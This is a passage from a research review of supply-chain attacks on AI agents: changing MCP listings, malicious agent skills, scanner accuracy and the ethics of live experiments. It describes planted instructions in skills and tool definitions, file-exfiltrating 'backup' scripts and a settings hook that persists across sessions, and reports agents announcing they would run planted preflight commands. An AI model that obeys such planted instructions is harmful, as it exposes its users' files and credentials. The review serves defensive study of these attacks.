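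Kraishan calls a change "silent" if the identifiers in a listing stay the same while its meaning or destination changes. By this definition, 40.6% of the 8,900 servers changed silently. About nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had a rewritten description. Every rewrite counts, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake, so the word "silent" sounds more alarming than it should. Anyone can also see the changes by comparing versions in the public registry. They are silent only in that MCP does not alert users who have already installed the server.

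Endpoint changes matter more. Kraishan found 370 servers (4.2% of the 8,900) that kept their name in the registry but moved a remote endpoint to a different host. The share among servers with a remote endpoint must be higher, because some of the 8,900 offer only packages and have no endpoint. Kraishan expects most of the moves to be routine hosting changes, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

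Among the servers that changed, the median time from publication to the first change was zero days. Kraishan goes too far in inferring that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day, because the median leaves out every server that never changed. Also, someone who installs a server months after its publisher corrected the listing reviews the corrected version.

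### Are servers that change less secure?

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for 31 text patterns in eight classes of weakness. The scanner flagged at least one severe weakness in 1,599 of them (11.1%). In most cases, the server accepted network connections too freely, for example without a login.

Scanners like this raise many false alarms, so Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand, 42 from each of seven classes. Only 165 (56%) were real. The accuracy varied widely between classes:

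| Class of weakness | Real findings out of 42 | Share of servers flagged | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 39 | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Open network access | 30 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Outside input that reaches a command | 7 | 1.06% | 0.18% |

The correction multiplies the share of flagged servers by the share of findings that were real. For commands, this gives 1.06% × 7/42, or about 0.18%. After correcting all the severe classes, Kraishan estimates that 7.6% of servers have a severe weakness. Kraishan also inspected 120 files that the scanner had not flagged and found a problem in two. One person did all the labelling, so a second reader might have reached somewhat different figures.

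Among the 6,699 scanned servers with more than one version, those with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a severe finding as those without (95% confidence interval 2.56–3.42). Odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without one, so this does not mean a finding was 2.96 times as likely. For example, if 10 in every 100 servers without silent changes had a severe finding (odds of 10 to 90), multiplying those odds by 2.96 would give about 25 in every 100 servers with silent changes.

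The link is a correlation and does not show that changing a listing makes a server less secure. Kraishan suggests that both may result from immature development practices. Project size could also explain the link, because a larger project may change its listing more often and has more code for the scanner to flag. Kraishan found in the census that servers with more code files had higher odds of a severe finding, but the ratio of 2.96 does not adjust for this. The ratio also uses the scanner's raw findings, including the false alarms.

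Popularity was not a reliable sign of security either. A server's number of stars had almost no correlation with its number of findings. The most popular tenth of servers had the lowest share with a severe finding (7.5%), but the rest showed no steady trend. After Kraishan adjusted for factors such as size and age, servers with more stars had modestly lower odds of a severe finding.

The scanner found no overt tool poisoning (hidden instructions to the model in a tool's definition) in the 14,353 servers. If it detected every case, the true share would probably be below 0.03%. But it checked only tool definitions extracted from the code, and it extracted them from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Using 4,238 as the total, the upper limit would be about 0.09%.

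The scanner found nothing in this class, so the hand check also could not establish the scanner's accuracy for it. Disguised instructions could escape the scanner's patterns, and a server whose operator plans to add hostile instructions later would pass the scan. The result is still evidence that the obvious form of the attack was rare in public code in August 2026.

### How much changes in a month?

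Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, used 120 saved copies of the same registry to follow it from 30 April to 28 July 2026, as it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. For each server in each copy, he computed one hash of the whole entry and another of the description alone. A server counted as changed if its hash ever differed from the one at the start of the period, even if the publisher later restored the old text.

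Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions changed. Across three non-overlapping 30-day periods, the share of entries that changed ranged from 11.4% to 12.3%. Over 89 days, 19.1% of entries and 6.9% of descriptions changed, but these figures are based on the registry in early May, when it was much smaller.

Bharti observed 18,748 servers often enough to compare them, and 75.2% never changed. The most active 5% produced 61.2% of all changes.

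New servers changed most often. Bharti recorded 38.0 changes per 1,000 server-days in a server's first week, compared with 6.9 in its tenth. Only servers that arrived early could reach a tenth week during the study, which explains part of this difference. Among servers that Bharti could follow at every age, the rate still fell from 20.2 to 6.9. This fits Kraishan's finding that first changes often come on the day of publication.

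Entries also disappeared and came back. Bharti counted 778 returns, and in 43 of them the entry had changed. A changed entry could mean that someone new had taken over the name, but the data do not include ownership, and a stranger would need control of the GitHub account or domain to which the registry ties the name. Temporary faults in the registry or the copying process more likely explain most of the returns, since nearly all the entries came back identical.

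Even slow change can leave a scanner with outdated results. Bharti runs a scanner that uses a language model to judge registry descriptions. On 28 July, 747 of its 18,543 current verdicts (4.0%) applied to descriptions that were no longer in the registry. In 368 of these cases, the publisher had changed the text after the verdict. The other 379 verdicts were out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry.

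### Why a daily rate gives the wrong monthly figure

On a typical day, 1.465% of entries in Bharti's data changed. It is tempting to turn this into a monthly figure by compounding. If 1.465% change each day, 98.535% stay the same, so the share that changes at least once in 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 0.358, or 35.8%.

The measured share was 11.9%, about a third of the calculated share. The calculation gives too high a figure because it assumes that every server has the same chance of changing each day, regardless of whether it has changed before, while many changes come from servers that have already changed.

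The daily rate of change doesn't determine how many different servers change over time. If 15 servers in a registry of 1,000 change every day, there are 450 changes after 30 days. Those changes affect only 1.5% of the registry if the same 15 servers change each time, but about 36% if a new random set of 15 changes each day. In Bharti's data, 15,805 changes came from only 4,652 servers, an average of 3.4 each.

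The error grows with time. Compounding predicts that 73.1% of entries change within 89 days, nearly four times the measured 19.1%.

Publication dates can also overstate how many servers have changed. At the end of the study, 36.7% of servers had a current version less than 30 days old, but that share includes servers that had only just joined the registry, so it doesn't confirm the compounded figure. Measuring how many approved servers have changed requires comparing each server on a fixed list with its earlier state, as Bharti did.

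Bharti finds that rechecking only the few servers that produce most of the changes would miss most of the rewritten descriptions.

### Changes to the tools themselves

A registry description summarizes the whole server in at most 100 characters and does not define its individual tools. An operator can rewrite every tool definition without changing the registry entry, so the 75.2% of servers with unchanged entries may include some whose tools changed completely.

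For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers from npm and compared the tools in each server's first version with those in its latest. Publishers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn 22.1%, a total of 54.6%. The most common kinds of change included rewritten tool descriptions and new tools.

These figures do not give a monthly rate, because the time between the first and latest versions differs from server to server. The 515 servers are also a selected group, since Liu and colleagues started with 1,461 packages and kept only those they could get to run. Because these are npm packages, a user who stays on one version keeps the same tools, whereas a remote server's tools can change without the user updating anything.

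For remote servers, Liu and colleagues mainly measured whether they still worked. They tested 1,869 endpoints listed on Smithery, a hosting platform for MCP servers, every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The introduction to *MCPEvol-Bench* says 20.7% of servers were unavailable, but that figure is the fall in percentage points, and 48.0% of the endpoints were not working by the twelfth week.

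Most of the failures were error messages, which Liu and colleagues attribute to software conflicts after updates. An endpoint that worked during a review may therefore be unusable three months later. These errors are not evidence that a stranger could have taken over the address, because a server that returns an error is still online.

Even well-meant changes can disrupt an agent's work. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 make realistic changes to 123 servers and gave twelve models the same 201 tasks with different versions of the tools. Task completion scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. New and modified tools caused most of the problems, while removing redundant ones made little difference.

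### Why the percentages differ

The figures for MCP servers range from 3.3% to 54.6%, mainly because the studies compared different things over different periods.

| Study | What changed | Measured among | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Description, packages or endpoints | 8,900 servers with several versions | Up to 11 months | 51.1% |
| Kraishan | Host of a remote endpoint | The same 8,900 servers | Up to 11 months | 4.2% |
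| Bharti | Any part of the registry entry | All servers listed at the start | 30 days | 11.9% |
| Bharti | Description in the registry | All servers listed at the start | 30 days | 3.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tools modified or withdrawn | Tools in the first versions of 515 npm servers | First to latest version | 54.6% |

Kraishan's 51.1% and Bharti's 11.9% come from the same registry, and most of the gap disappears when the denominators are similar. Kraishan found changes in 21.0% of all servers, including those with only one version. Bharti found changes in 24.8% of the 18,748 servers he could compare over the full 89 days. The close match is partly coincidence, because Kraishan covered a longer period but fewer parts of each entry.

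Bharti's 24.8% is higher than his 89-day figure of 19.1% because it includes servers that joined during the study. The 19.1% covers only servers already listed at the start, which tended to be past their busiest weeks.

The 11.9% figure is the most relevant one for someone who approved a server a month ago and wants to know whether its registry entry has changed. The rate is probably lower for servers that have been listed for months and higher for those that appeared last week. None of these studies gives a comparable rate for the tool definitions of a remote server.

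### How many of the changes are hostile?

None of the three studies measures how many changes were malicious. Kraishan does not claim that any of the 370 endpoint moves was an attack. Liu and colleagues sorted changes by form, such as a new tool or an extra parameter, not by intent. Bharti compared hashes, which show that a text changed but not whether the publisher fixed an error, renamed a product or tried to evade a scanner.

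Bharti checked whether publishers tried to evade his scanner by rewriting their descriptions after it had publicly flagged their servers. Descriptions of flagged servers changed at 0.93 times the usual rate, so there was no sign of evasion. But he had little data on these servers, and their publishers may not have known about the flags.

The known attacks can't be used to estimate a rate either. The postmark-mcp and Paperclip cases show that hostile changes happen, but security firms reported them because they were hostile, and nobody counted the harmless updates that other publishers made in the same weeks.

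To estimate what share of changes are hostile, researchers would have to investigate a large random sample of them. If they examined 300 of the 15,805 changes in Bharti's data and found nothing hostile, the true share could still be as high as about 1%, or about 158 changes.

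## How are supply-chain attacks on agents studied?

Software can detect that a resource has changed, but determining whether it is malicious takes more work. Researchers can search registries for suspicious text and code, run what they find in isolation, give an agent a malicious resource in a test, or release a harmless imitation of one to real users. These methods measure different things, so the percentages they produce can't be compared directly.

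| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling registries | How many listed resources contain suspicious text or code | Whether the code runs, and whether its author meant harm |
| Running suspects in an isolated environment | What a resource does under the conditions of the test | What it does later, on another machine or after a trigger the test did not supply |
| Giving agents prepared malicious resources | How often a particular agent goes along with a particular attack | How often users come across such attacks |
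| Releasing a harmless imitation | Whether an attack gets past real registries, users and agents | How many people it reached, unless the researchers collect data about them |

### From 98,380 skills to 157 confirmed cases

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) crawled registries of agent skills and ran skills in isolation. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community registries that index public GitHub repositories.

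They searched the skills for 14 patterns, such as code that reads access keys or a command that downloads a script and runs it. They also had GPT-5.2 read each SKILL.md, because harmful instructions in ordinary prose are hard to find by matching text. The search produced 4,287 candidates, or 4.4% of the collection.

The researchers then ran every candidate several times in a sandboxed container. Each container held fake access keys, so the researchers could detect any skill that sent them out. Monitoring software also recorded network connections and the files each skill opened, and it found at least one warning sign in 762 skills. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and counted a skill as malicious only if both thought it was at least probably so. They confirmed 157, which is 0.16% of the collection. Most of the 605 they rejected were legitimate tools whose normal functions look suspicious,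 such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defences.

Running a skill's code helps catch attacks that a reader could easily miss. One confirmed malicious skill was a copy of a legitimate skill for PowerPoint files, with three lines added to a file of nearly 500 lines. The added lines had the agent run a "backup" script, which could easily pass for a sensible precaution but uploaded the user's files to an outside server.

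The 157 cases are well supported, but the 0.16% is a minimum because the procedure probably missed many others. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds. When Liu, Chen and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, they classified 1.9% as attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If that rate holds for all 4,130, the runs missed about 80 such attacks, half the number found. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that the runs had not activated, which corresponds to roughly 3,850 skills overall. The paper does not establish how many of these are hostile, but if one in ten were, the total would more than triple.

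Their reported precision of 99.6% does not resolve this. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are actually malicious. The researchers measured it on 150 of the 157 malicious skills that the same procedure had confirmed and 150 harmless skills that had matched none of the patterns, so the test left out the difficult cases in between.

The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. The researchers treat the removals as independent confirmation. They are some support, but a registry may also remove a reported skill as a precaution.

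### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, crawled the same two registries a month earlier and flagged 8,126 of 31,132 skills (26.1%). That is about 160 times the share of confirmed malicious skills, mainly because they counted vulnerabilities, which can be honest mistakes.

About half of the flagged skills (12.8% of the total) had only low-severity problems, such as a dependency without a fixed version. Another 5.2% of all skills had a high-severity pattern, which the researchers say strongly suggests malicious intent. Their closer reading of the 87 skills they considered most dangerous gives less support for that, since only 23 showed clear signs of intent. The rest could have resulted from carelessness, such as a real backup tool that sends files to the wrong place.

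This kind of count is especially unreliable for security tools. In a smaller sample, the scanner flagged 67.4% of the skills for security work, but when the researchers read 60 of the flagged skills, they found that about two-thirds behaved as a security tool should. They advise treating the overall 26.1% as "patterns warranting review".

The low-severity findings still matter for the risk of changes after approval, because they include packages that aren't pinned to a specific version. Counting vulnerabilities is a reasonable way to measure that exposure, but it poorly reflects how many attackers are exploiting it.

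### Building malicious skills for a benchmark

With so few confirmed cases, it is hard to test whether a scanner works. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, assembled 3,944 malicious skills, of which a language model wrote 3,214. They produced the generated ones as follows:

1. They chose a type of attack, a harmful behaviour and a way to hide it. The benchmark covers 108 such combinations.
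2. A version of Qwen3.5-35B modified to stop it refusing requests received examples of real attacks and a harmless skill to imitate. It wrote a malicious skill and a list of signs that would show the attack had worked.
3. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, loaded the skill in a container and received a request that fitted the skill's advertised purpose.
4. A program searched the records of the run for the listed signs, such as a connection to a certain domain. GPT-5.4-mini also judged the run, and either check was enough to accept the skill.
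5. If both checks failed, the model received feedback and tried again, up to three times.

Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. The rate was 94.5% for attacks in code but only 75.8% for attacks that relied on written instructions.

Guo and colleagues accepted an instruction-attack sample if the agent either followed the planted instruction or recognised and refused it. This makes sense for a collection meant to test scanners, since a refused attack is still an attack, but it means the 75.8% is not a success rate against agents. The evidence for attacks in code is firmer, because the program could usually find the expected file, process or network activity in the records.

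### What the real samples have in common

The benchmark also contains 703 malicious skills that attackers published on ClawHub. Of these, 607 (86.3%) required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first, the method used in the ClawHavoc campaign. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills (81%).

The researchers' search method may have increased this concentration. They started from skills named in public reports, then looked for others by the same accounts. This collects large campaigns efficiently but could easily miss an attacker who published one skill and never appeared in a report. The share among all malicious skills on ClawHub could therefore be lower than the 81% found in this collection.

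*Do Not Mention This to the User* has a similar problem, although its researchers began with a broad crawl. One publisher made 85 of the 157 confirmed skills (54.1%) from a single template that imitated different brands. An average over all 157 therefore mostly reflects that template. Counting publishers or campaigns alongside skills would make such results easier to interpret.

A few of the real samples on ClawHub, twelve in all, targeted the agent's own goals, identity, rules or sessions instead of installing ordinary malware. One, project-init, added a command to Claude Code's settings that downloads and runs the attacker's code at the start of every session. The code runs even if the user never uses the skill again, and the attacker can change it at any time. A scanner trained only on fake prerequisites would probably miss this attack.

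### How the scanners scored

Guo and colleagues tested ten scanners on all 3,944 malicious skills and on 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which they treated as harmless. They ran two of the scanners in two configurations each. Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flagged.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | Harmless skills flagged, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | 80.5% | 98.4% | 937 |
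| Cisco Skill Scanner (with a language model) | 71.4% | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 84.6% | 86.6% | 620 |
| SkillScan-Security | 56.6% | 84.0% | 2,542 |
| LLM Guard | 59.1% | 44.6% | 1,215 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (rules only) | 78.5% | 35.6% | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 93.2% | 28.7% | 82 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner (rules only) | 67.3% | 28.7% | 548 |
| VirusTotal | 99.5% | 21.6% | 4 |
| Panguard Skill Auditor (rules only) | 76.2% | 18.6% | 229 |
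| SkillScan | 70.0% | 14.5% | 244 |
| Skill Security Scan | 28.5% | 8.7% | 858 |

The three scanners with the highest recall all use a language model to read the instructions and code together. They also flag many harmless skills, because installing a helper program or asking for an access key can be a normal part of a task.

In the detailed results of *MalSkillBench*, Sentry's full scanner caught 97.6% of attacks in written instructions and more than 91% of each kind of harmful behaviour. These results contradict the abstract's claim that the strongest scanner "collapses" on attacks in instructions. Other scanners did perform worse on them, such as AI-Infra-Guard, which caught about 99% of attacks in code but 74.8% of attacks in instructions.

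The ranking changes on the 703 real samples alone. VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6% to 87.9%, and Snyk's from 28.7% to 77.2%, while AI-Infra-Guard's falls to 74.0%. VirusTotal detected 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware, but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. Its overall recall on the real samples is high because most of them deliver malware. Antivirus firms may also have learned to recognise some of these files after the publication of the reports that the researchers used to find them.

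VirusTotal's four false alarms should be interpreted with similar caution, because the harmless set came from skills that had passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal. A skill that VirusTotal had blocked was unlikely to be in the set.

Nor would the precision figures hold in a real registry. Half the skills in the benchmark are malicious, and precision depends on that share. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 0.16% of them are malicious, as in the January crawl. Sentry's full scanner flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless skills, a false-alarm rate of 23.4%. At the same rates, it would

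- catch 160 × 0.984, or about 157, malicious skills, and
- flag 99,840 × 0.234, or about 23,400, harmless ones.

If 0.16% of skills were malicious, only about 0.7% of its alerts would be correct, compared with 80.5% in the benchmark. The real share of malicious skills is probably higher, and the false-alarm rate may differ for less popular skills. But even if 5% of the registry were malicious, fewer than one alert in five would be correct.

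### Testing whether an agent goes along

A scanner's score does not measure what an agent would do with a skill that gets through. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this with Transurban, a toll-road operator, in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*.

In one study, researchers took 471 Linux commands from a public library of known attack techniques. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description for every command, which produced 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a "mandatory preflight" step, a check that the agent had to run before starting work. The researchers then asked the agent to read the project's files and the available skills, and then build a simple web app.

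The agents were Gemini CLI with gemini-3-flash and Qwen Code with qwen3-coder-plus. Qwen3-Coder dates from 2025, and Google has since released newer Flash models, so neither result is a good guide to how the strongest current agents would behave.

Yang and colleagues report that the attack succeeded in 95.5–96.1% of Gemini CLI's runs and 71.6–74.0% of Qwen Code's, depending on the scoring rule. However, they counted a run as a success if the agent said it would execute the command, for example by writing "I will run the preflight command". When they checked for actual execution, they found it in only one of 5,629 runs.

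The researchers explain that the runs had a 120-second limit and that the test environment restricted what the agents could do. They argue that the agent's decision is what matters for security. That decision is worth measuring, but an agent can announce a step and then skip it, or look at the command more closely and decide against running it. The small tests of HalluSquatting by Spira and colleagues are better evidence of execution because the planted code ran in them.

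Qwen Code's intent was also difficult to judge. Three small language models read the transcripts and voted. Their individual votes would have put its rate at 94.8%, 72.3% and 22.4%, and they agreed with one another no more often than expected by chance. One researcher then labelled a sample by hand, mostly runs on which the models had disagreed, and this led to an estimate of 70.9%. That supports the reported average, although a second person might have read the ambiguous transcripts differently.

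Agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 1.99% of all runs. More often, they avoided the attack because they overlooked the preflight step or mentioned it without agreeing to run it. Qwen Code also declined some steps because they were unrelated to building a web app. An agent that ignores one attack by accident may not ignore the next, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence that the agent recognises the danger.

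Yang and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on the risk, since an attacker could use a cleverer disguise. But the test also made the attack easier, because the agents could do anything without asking permission and the request directed them to read the skills. The test used only one task and one disguise, so it is hard to say which of these effects is larger.

### Dead links, deleted skills and download counts

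A stored copy of a skill preserves its files but not the pages it links to, so the copy doesn't record the change when an attack alters a linked page. For example, a stored copy of brand-landingpage is the same before and after AIR's page swap.

Running a skill does not necessarily reveal harmful content that it fetches from a website. Liu, Chen and colleagues write in their ethics statement that their containers recorded outgoing traffic but never forwarded it. This protected other people's systems, but a skill that tried to fetch its harmful part from a website would have received nothing. The researchers could still notice a connection to a domain that the skill's documentation did not mention, but AIR's domain was in the documentation. To test this kind of attack, researchers could host the linked page on their own server, run the agent, replace the page and run the agent again.

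Registries also delete malicious skills, which protects users but removes evidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that 7,353 (17.3%) of the skills they tried to collect no longer existed. If malicious skills are more likely to disappear, a crawl of the remaining skills will undercount them.

Guo and colleagues recovered deleted skills from the history of their Git repositories. They compared each recovered version with the original report, because a later version might no longer contain the harmful part. This method works only if the history survives. An ordinary web page has no such public record, so once its operator reverses a change, researchers depend on web archives or on someone having saved a copy beforehand.

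Download counts are poor evidence that a malicious skill harmed anyone. *Agent Skills in the Wild* describes a backup skill that stole credentials and was downloaded 2,847 times, and a code-review skill that contained hidden instructions and had 312 GitHub stars. The researchers conclude that such skills had "achieved significant user adoption". Neither number shows that an agent ran the harmful part. Better evidence would be stolen data on the attacker's server, or records from users' machines showing that the harmful part ran.

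### The ethics of live experiments

Releasing an imitation, as AIR did, can provide evidence that an experiment in a container can't, because it tests the maintainers who accept a skill, the people who install it and the agents that follow its links. But the maintainers and users don't know they are being tested, and telling them beforehand would probably change how they act.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by working with a company that agrees to the test and informs its staff afterwards. The result would then apply only to that company's staff and agents. On an open registry, nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone who might install the skill. The maintainers of the collection that lists it also take part without consenting, and users may trust them less afterwards.

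The amount of data a study collects also matters. AIR's script sent back users' email addresses, which identify people and sometimes their employers. AIR could have estimated how many machines ran the script by having each one generate a random number and send only that. It would have been harder to avoid counting someone with several machines more than once, but a leak would have exposed much less.

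Researchers can sometimes show that an attack is possible without delivering any content. Holzbauer and colleagues, for example, identified GitHub repositories open to takeover without putting any files at the old addresses. They therefore avoided running code on strangers' machines, but could not measure how many agents would have followed a hostile copy.

Liu, Chen and colleagues limited deception to the fake keys in their containers. They reported all 157 malicious skills before publication and withheld the addresses of the repositories. Other researchers can get the full samples only if they explain why they need them and agree not to share them. Guo and colleagues published their dataset openly, which makes their scanner results easier to check but also gives attackers thousands of worked examples. Many of the techniques were already public, which reduces the added risk.

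Researchers also need to plan how a live experiment will end, because installed copies of the skill still contain their address. If AIR let its registration of stitch-design.ai lapse, a stranger could register the domain and control what the remaining users' agents fetch from it.

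## What can an audit before installation find?

Before installing a skill, a user can run a scanner on it or read the scan results its registry displays. Scanners can find a good deal of harmful code and text in a skill's files. Most do not open the pages the files link to, so a reviewer has to check those separately.

### How scanners work

The simplest scanners compare a skill's files with a list of patterns. A rule might look for a command that downloads and runs a script, or for the words "ignore" and "instructions" close together. Rules are fast. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that three of four rule-based scanners needed at most four seconds per skill. But rules find only what the people who wrote them anticipated. On a set of attacks written mostly in ordinary English, Cisco's rules caught 7.5% and NVIDIA's caught 11.8%.

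Data-flow analysis follows a value through a program. Suppose a script reads an access key on line 5 and sends a variable to a web server on line 40. Each line may look normal by itself, but data-flow analysis can show that the variable contains the key. Cisco's Skill Scanner does this for Python and shell code. The method can't trace an upload that is written in SKILL.md as an instruction to the agent instead of as code.

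A language model can analyze prose and code together and assess whether they fit the skill's purpose. In Cisco's scanner, the model can add findings or raise their severity, but it cannot remove those produced by rules. In NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a model reviews all the findings and drops those it cannot confirm. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses an agent that explores the files, audits them and then reviews its own findings. In tests by Yang and colleagues, scans that used a model cost between 0.04 and 55 US cents per skill, and the more expensive ones were not more accurate.

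Reading every skill in a large registry in full with a strong model takes a lot of compute. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) instead use a small model to rank each skill's passages by how strongly the model attends to them, and a larger model to judge only the top passages. They scanned about 134,000 skills, reviewed 359 that were flagged, and confirmed that 131 were malicious. They report a precision of 83%, but 131 out of 359 is 36%, and including tools made for attacking other systems raises the total only to 211, or 59%.

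Another method compares what a skill declares with what it does. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* describes a tool that sorts capabilities into 29 types, such as reading credentials or sending data over a network. The tool makes one list of a skill's capabilities from its header and descriptions and another from its code and instructions, then compares the two. It found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry.

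Most of these mismatches were probably careless documentation. Unit 42 attributes 81.1% of the ones it classified to developers' oversights and 18.9% to hostile intent. It also places 5.0% of all skills in a top tier for multi-step attack patterns, about thirty times the share that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious in other registries. Unit 42 made these classifications by applying rules and a language model to the files alone, and it describes the flagged skills as candidates for review, not confirmed attacks. Comparing a skill's declared behavior with its actual behavior can also miss harmful links, because a skill that declares that it installs software from a web page matches its declaration whatever the page contains.

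The last method is a trial run in a sandbox, as in the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues. Some researchers run the same task with and without the skill and compare the results. A trial run reaches linked pages only if the task leads the agent to them and the sandbox allows outbound traffic. It also tests only the version of a page that was online that day.

| Method | What it examines | Does it open links? |
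|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Text and code in the skill's files | No, although a rule can flag an address |
| Data-flow analysis | Code in the files | No |
| Language model | Prose and code, sometimes only selected passages | Only if it has web access |
| Declared against actual behaviour | Header, code and instructions | No |
| Trial run | What happens during a test task | Only if the task reaches the link and the sandbox allows it |

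### What scanners do with a link

A scanner can report a link without opening it. Snyk's *awesome-ai-security-overview* (2026), a 24 March audit on Skills.sh, covers a skill that has the agent fetch a README file from GitHub. Snyk's scanner rated the skill medium risk, gave the file's full address and warned that this outside content could influence what the agent does. Even if the file is harmless, the warning shows the reviewer which page needs checking.

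Reviewers cannot count on such a warning for every setup page. Snyk's scanner is one of several built into Skills.sh, and according to AIR, all of these scanners passed brand-landingpage.

Other reports concentrate on what the skill does on the user's machine. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* covers another skill that builds landing pages with Google's Stitch. All 64 of VirusTotal's antivirus engines passed it, while SkillSpector produced seven findings of low or medium severity, including that it installs the Stitch SDK without asking, saves the user's files and opens a browser. ClawHub advises users to make the agent ask first and to install a pinned version. None of the findings covers who controls the SDK's source, and pinning a version does not help if the wrong party controls it.

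Scanners also find hostile links and then dismiss them. Yang and colleagues tested skill-vetter, a set of audit instructions for a coding agent, with three models and found 177 cases in which it missed a malicious skill. In 92 of these cases, it identified the hostile instruction but dismissed it because the skill's files contained no code to carry it out. Some of those instructions sent the user to a script hosted elsewhere. Another scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, dismissed 90 findings for similar reasons and another 120 as outside its scope, which excludes risks in external components.

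If the code is hosted elsewhere, the reviewer needs to fetch and read it. Some scanners made the common mistake of blocking harmless skills only because they could not inspect everything. Reviewers should record a page that nobody has read as unread, because its absence from the scan doesn't show whether it is safe.

### How often scanners are wrong

Yang and colleagues ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. They tested the scanners that use a language model with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4, and the table gives the range of results across these models.

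| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security (rules) | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a model | 4.9–11.9% | 16.6–17.8% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, rules only | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector with a model | 5.8–31.3% | 7.0–22.2% |
| skill-vetter | 5.4–7.6% | 6.3–30.8% |
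| AI-Infra-Guard | 12.5–20.2% | 7.3–13.6% |

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of scanner. When skill-vetter used GPT-5.4 instead of Qwen3.6, it caught slightly more malicious skills but blocked almost five times as many harmless ones. A registry badge that does not name the model is therefore hard to interpret. Researchers had written nearly three-quarters of the malicious skills, and scores tended to be lower on skills from real registries.

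Verdicts can also change between identical runs. Over three runs on one set of real skills, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% of them and SkillSpector on 57.4%. The set was especially difficult because it came from the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed as malicious. Yang and colleagues reread those 157 and agreed that only 95 were malicious. They judged 34 harmless and left out the other 28 as risky or unclear. By their stricter standard, the share of skills in the original crawl confirmed as malicious falls from 0.16% to about 0.10%.

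Most false alarms come from operations that a legitimate skill may need. Of the findings that led to false alarms, 36% involve access to credentials or local settings. For example, one scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, for sending its access key to the service that issued it. Another 9% involve installers and remote code. SkillSpector flagged the official install command of the developer tool SDKMAN because someone could compromise its download source. That could happen with any installer, so the finding is a poor reason to reject the skill, though it does justify checking the source.

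*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), written by the maintainers of a library of research skills, describes the same problem. Eleven of their skills had a critical finding, and for eight of those the header says they use a credential such as an access key. The maintainers treat a skill that reads its own key and calls its own service as a known false alarm. They have an interest in dismissing such findings, but Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in other people's skills.

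### Do scanners agree with one another?

In its article about AIR's experiment, The Next Web cites a study, which it does not name, as finding that seven leading scanners rarely agree, with less than one in 500 of their flags in common. The Hacker News says only that scanners often disagree.

The closest match is the work of Holzbauer and colleagues, who used seven scanners, including their own analysis with GPT-5.3, but didn't run all seven on any one skill. They compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, and all five flagged the same 33. That is 0.12% of the skills, or about one in 820, which fits the article's figure. But it is about one in 255 of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged. If this is the source, the article has the wrong number of scanners and the wrong denominator.

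Requiring all five scanners to flag a skill is also a demanding test of agreement, because one scanner that flags very little can make it fail. The share flagged by only one scanner is more informative, at 6,032 of the 8,402 flagged skills (72%).

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, found much the same on ClawHub. They compared VirusTotal, a set of static rules and SkillSpector on 67,453 skills. Of the skills flagged by at least one of the three, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

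The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal combines about 70 antivirus engines and services that rate the reputation of web addresses, so it mainly finds known malware. SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub classified as malicious in its final verdict, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector had flagged 14. SkillSpector had also flagged 75.3% of the 25,504 skills that ClawHub classified as suspicious.

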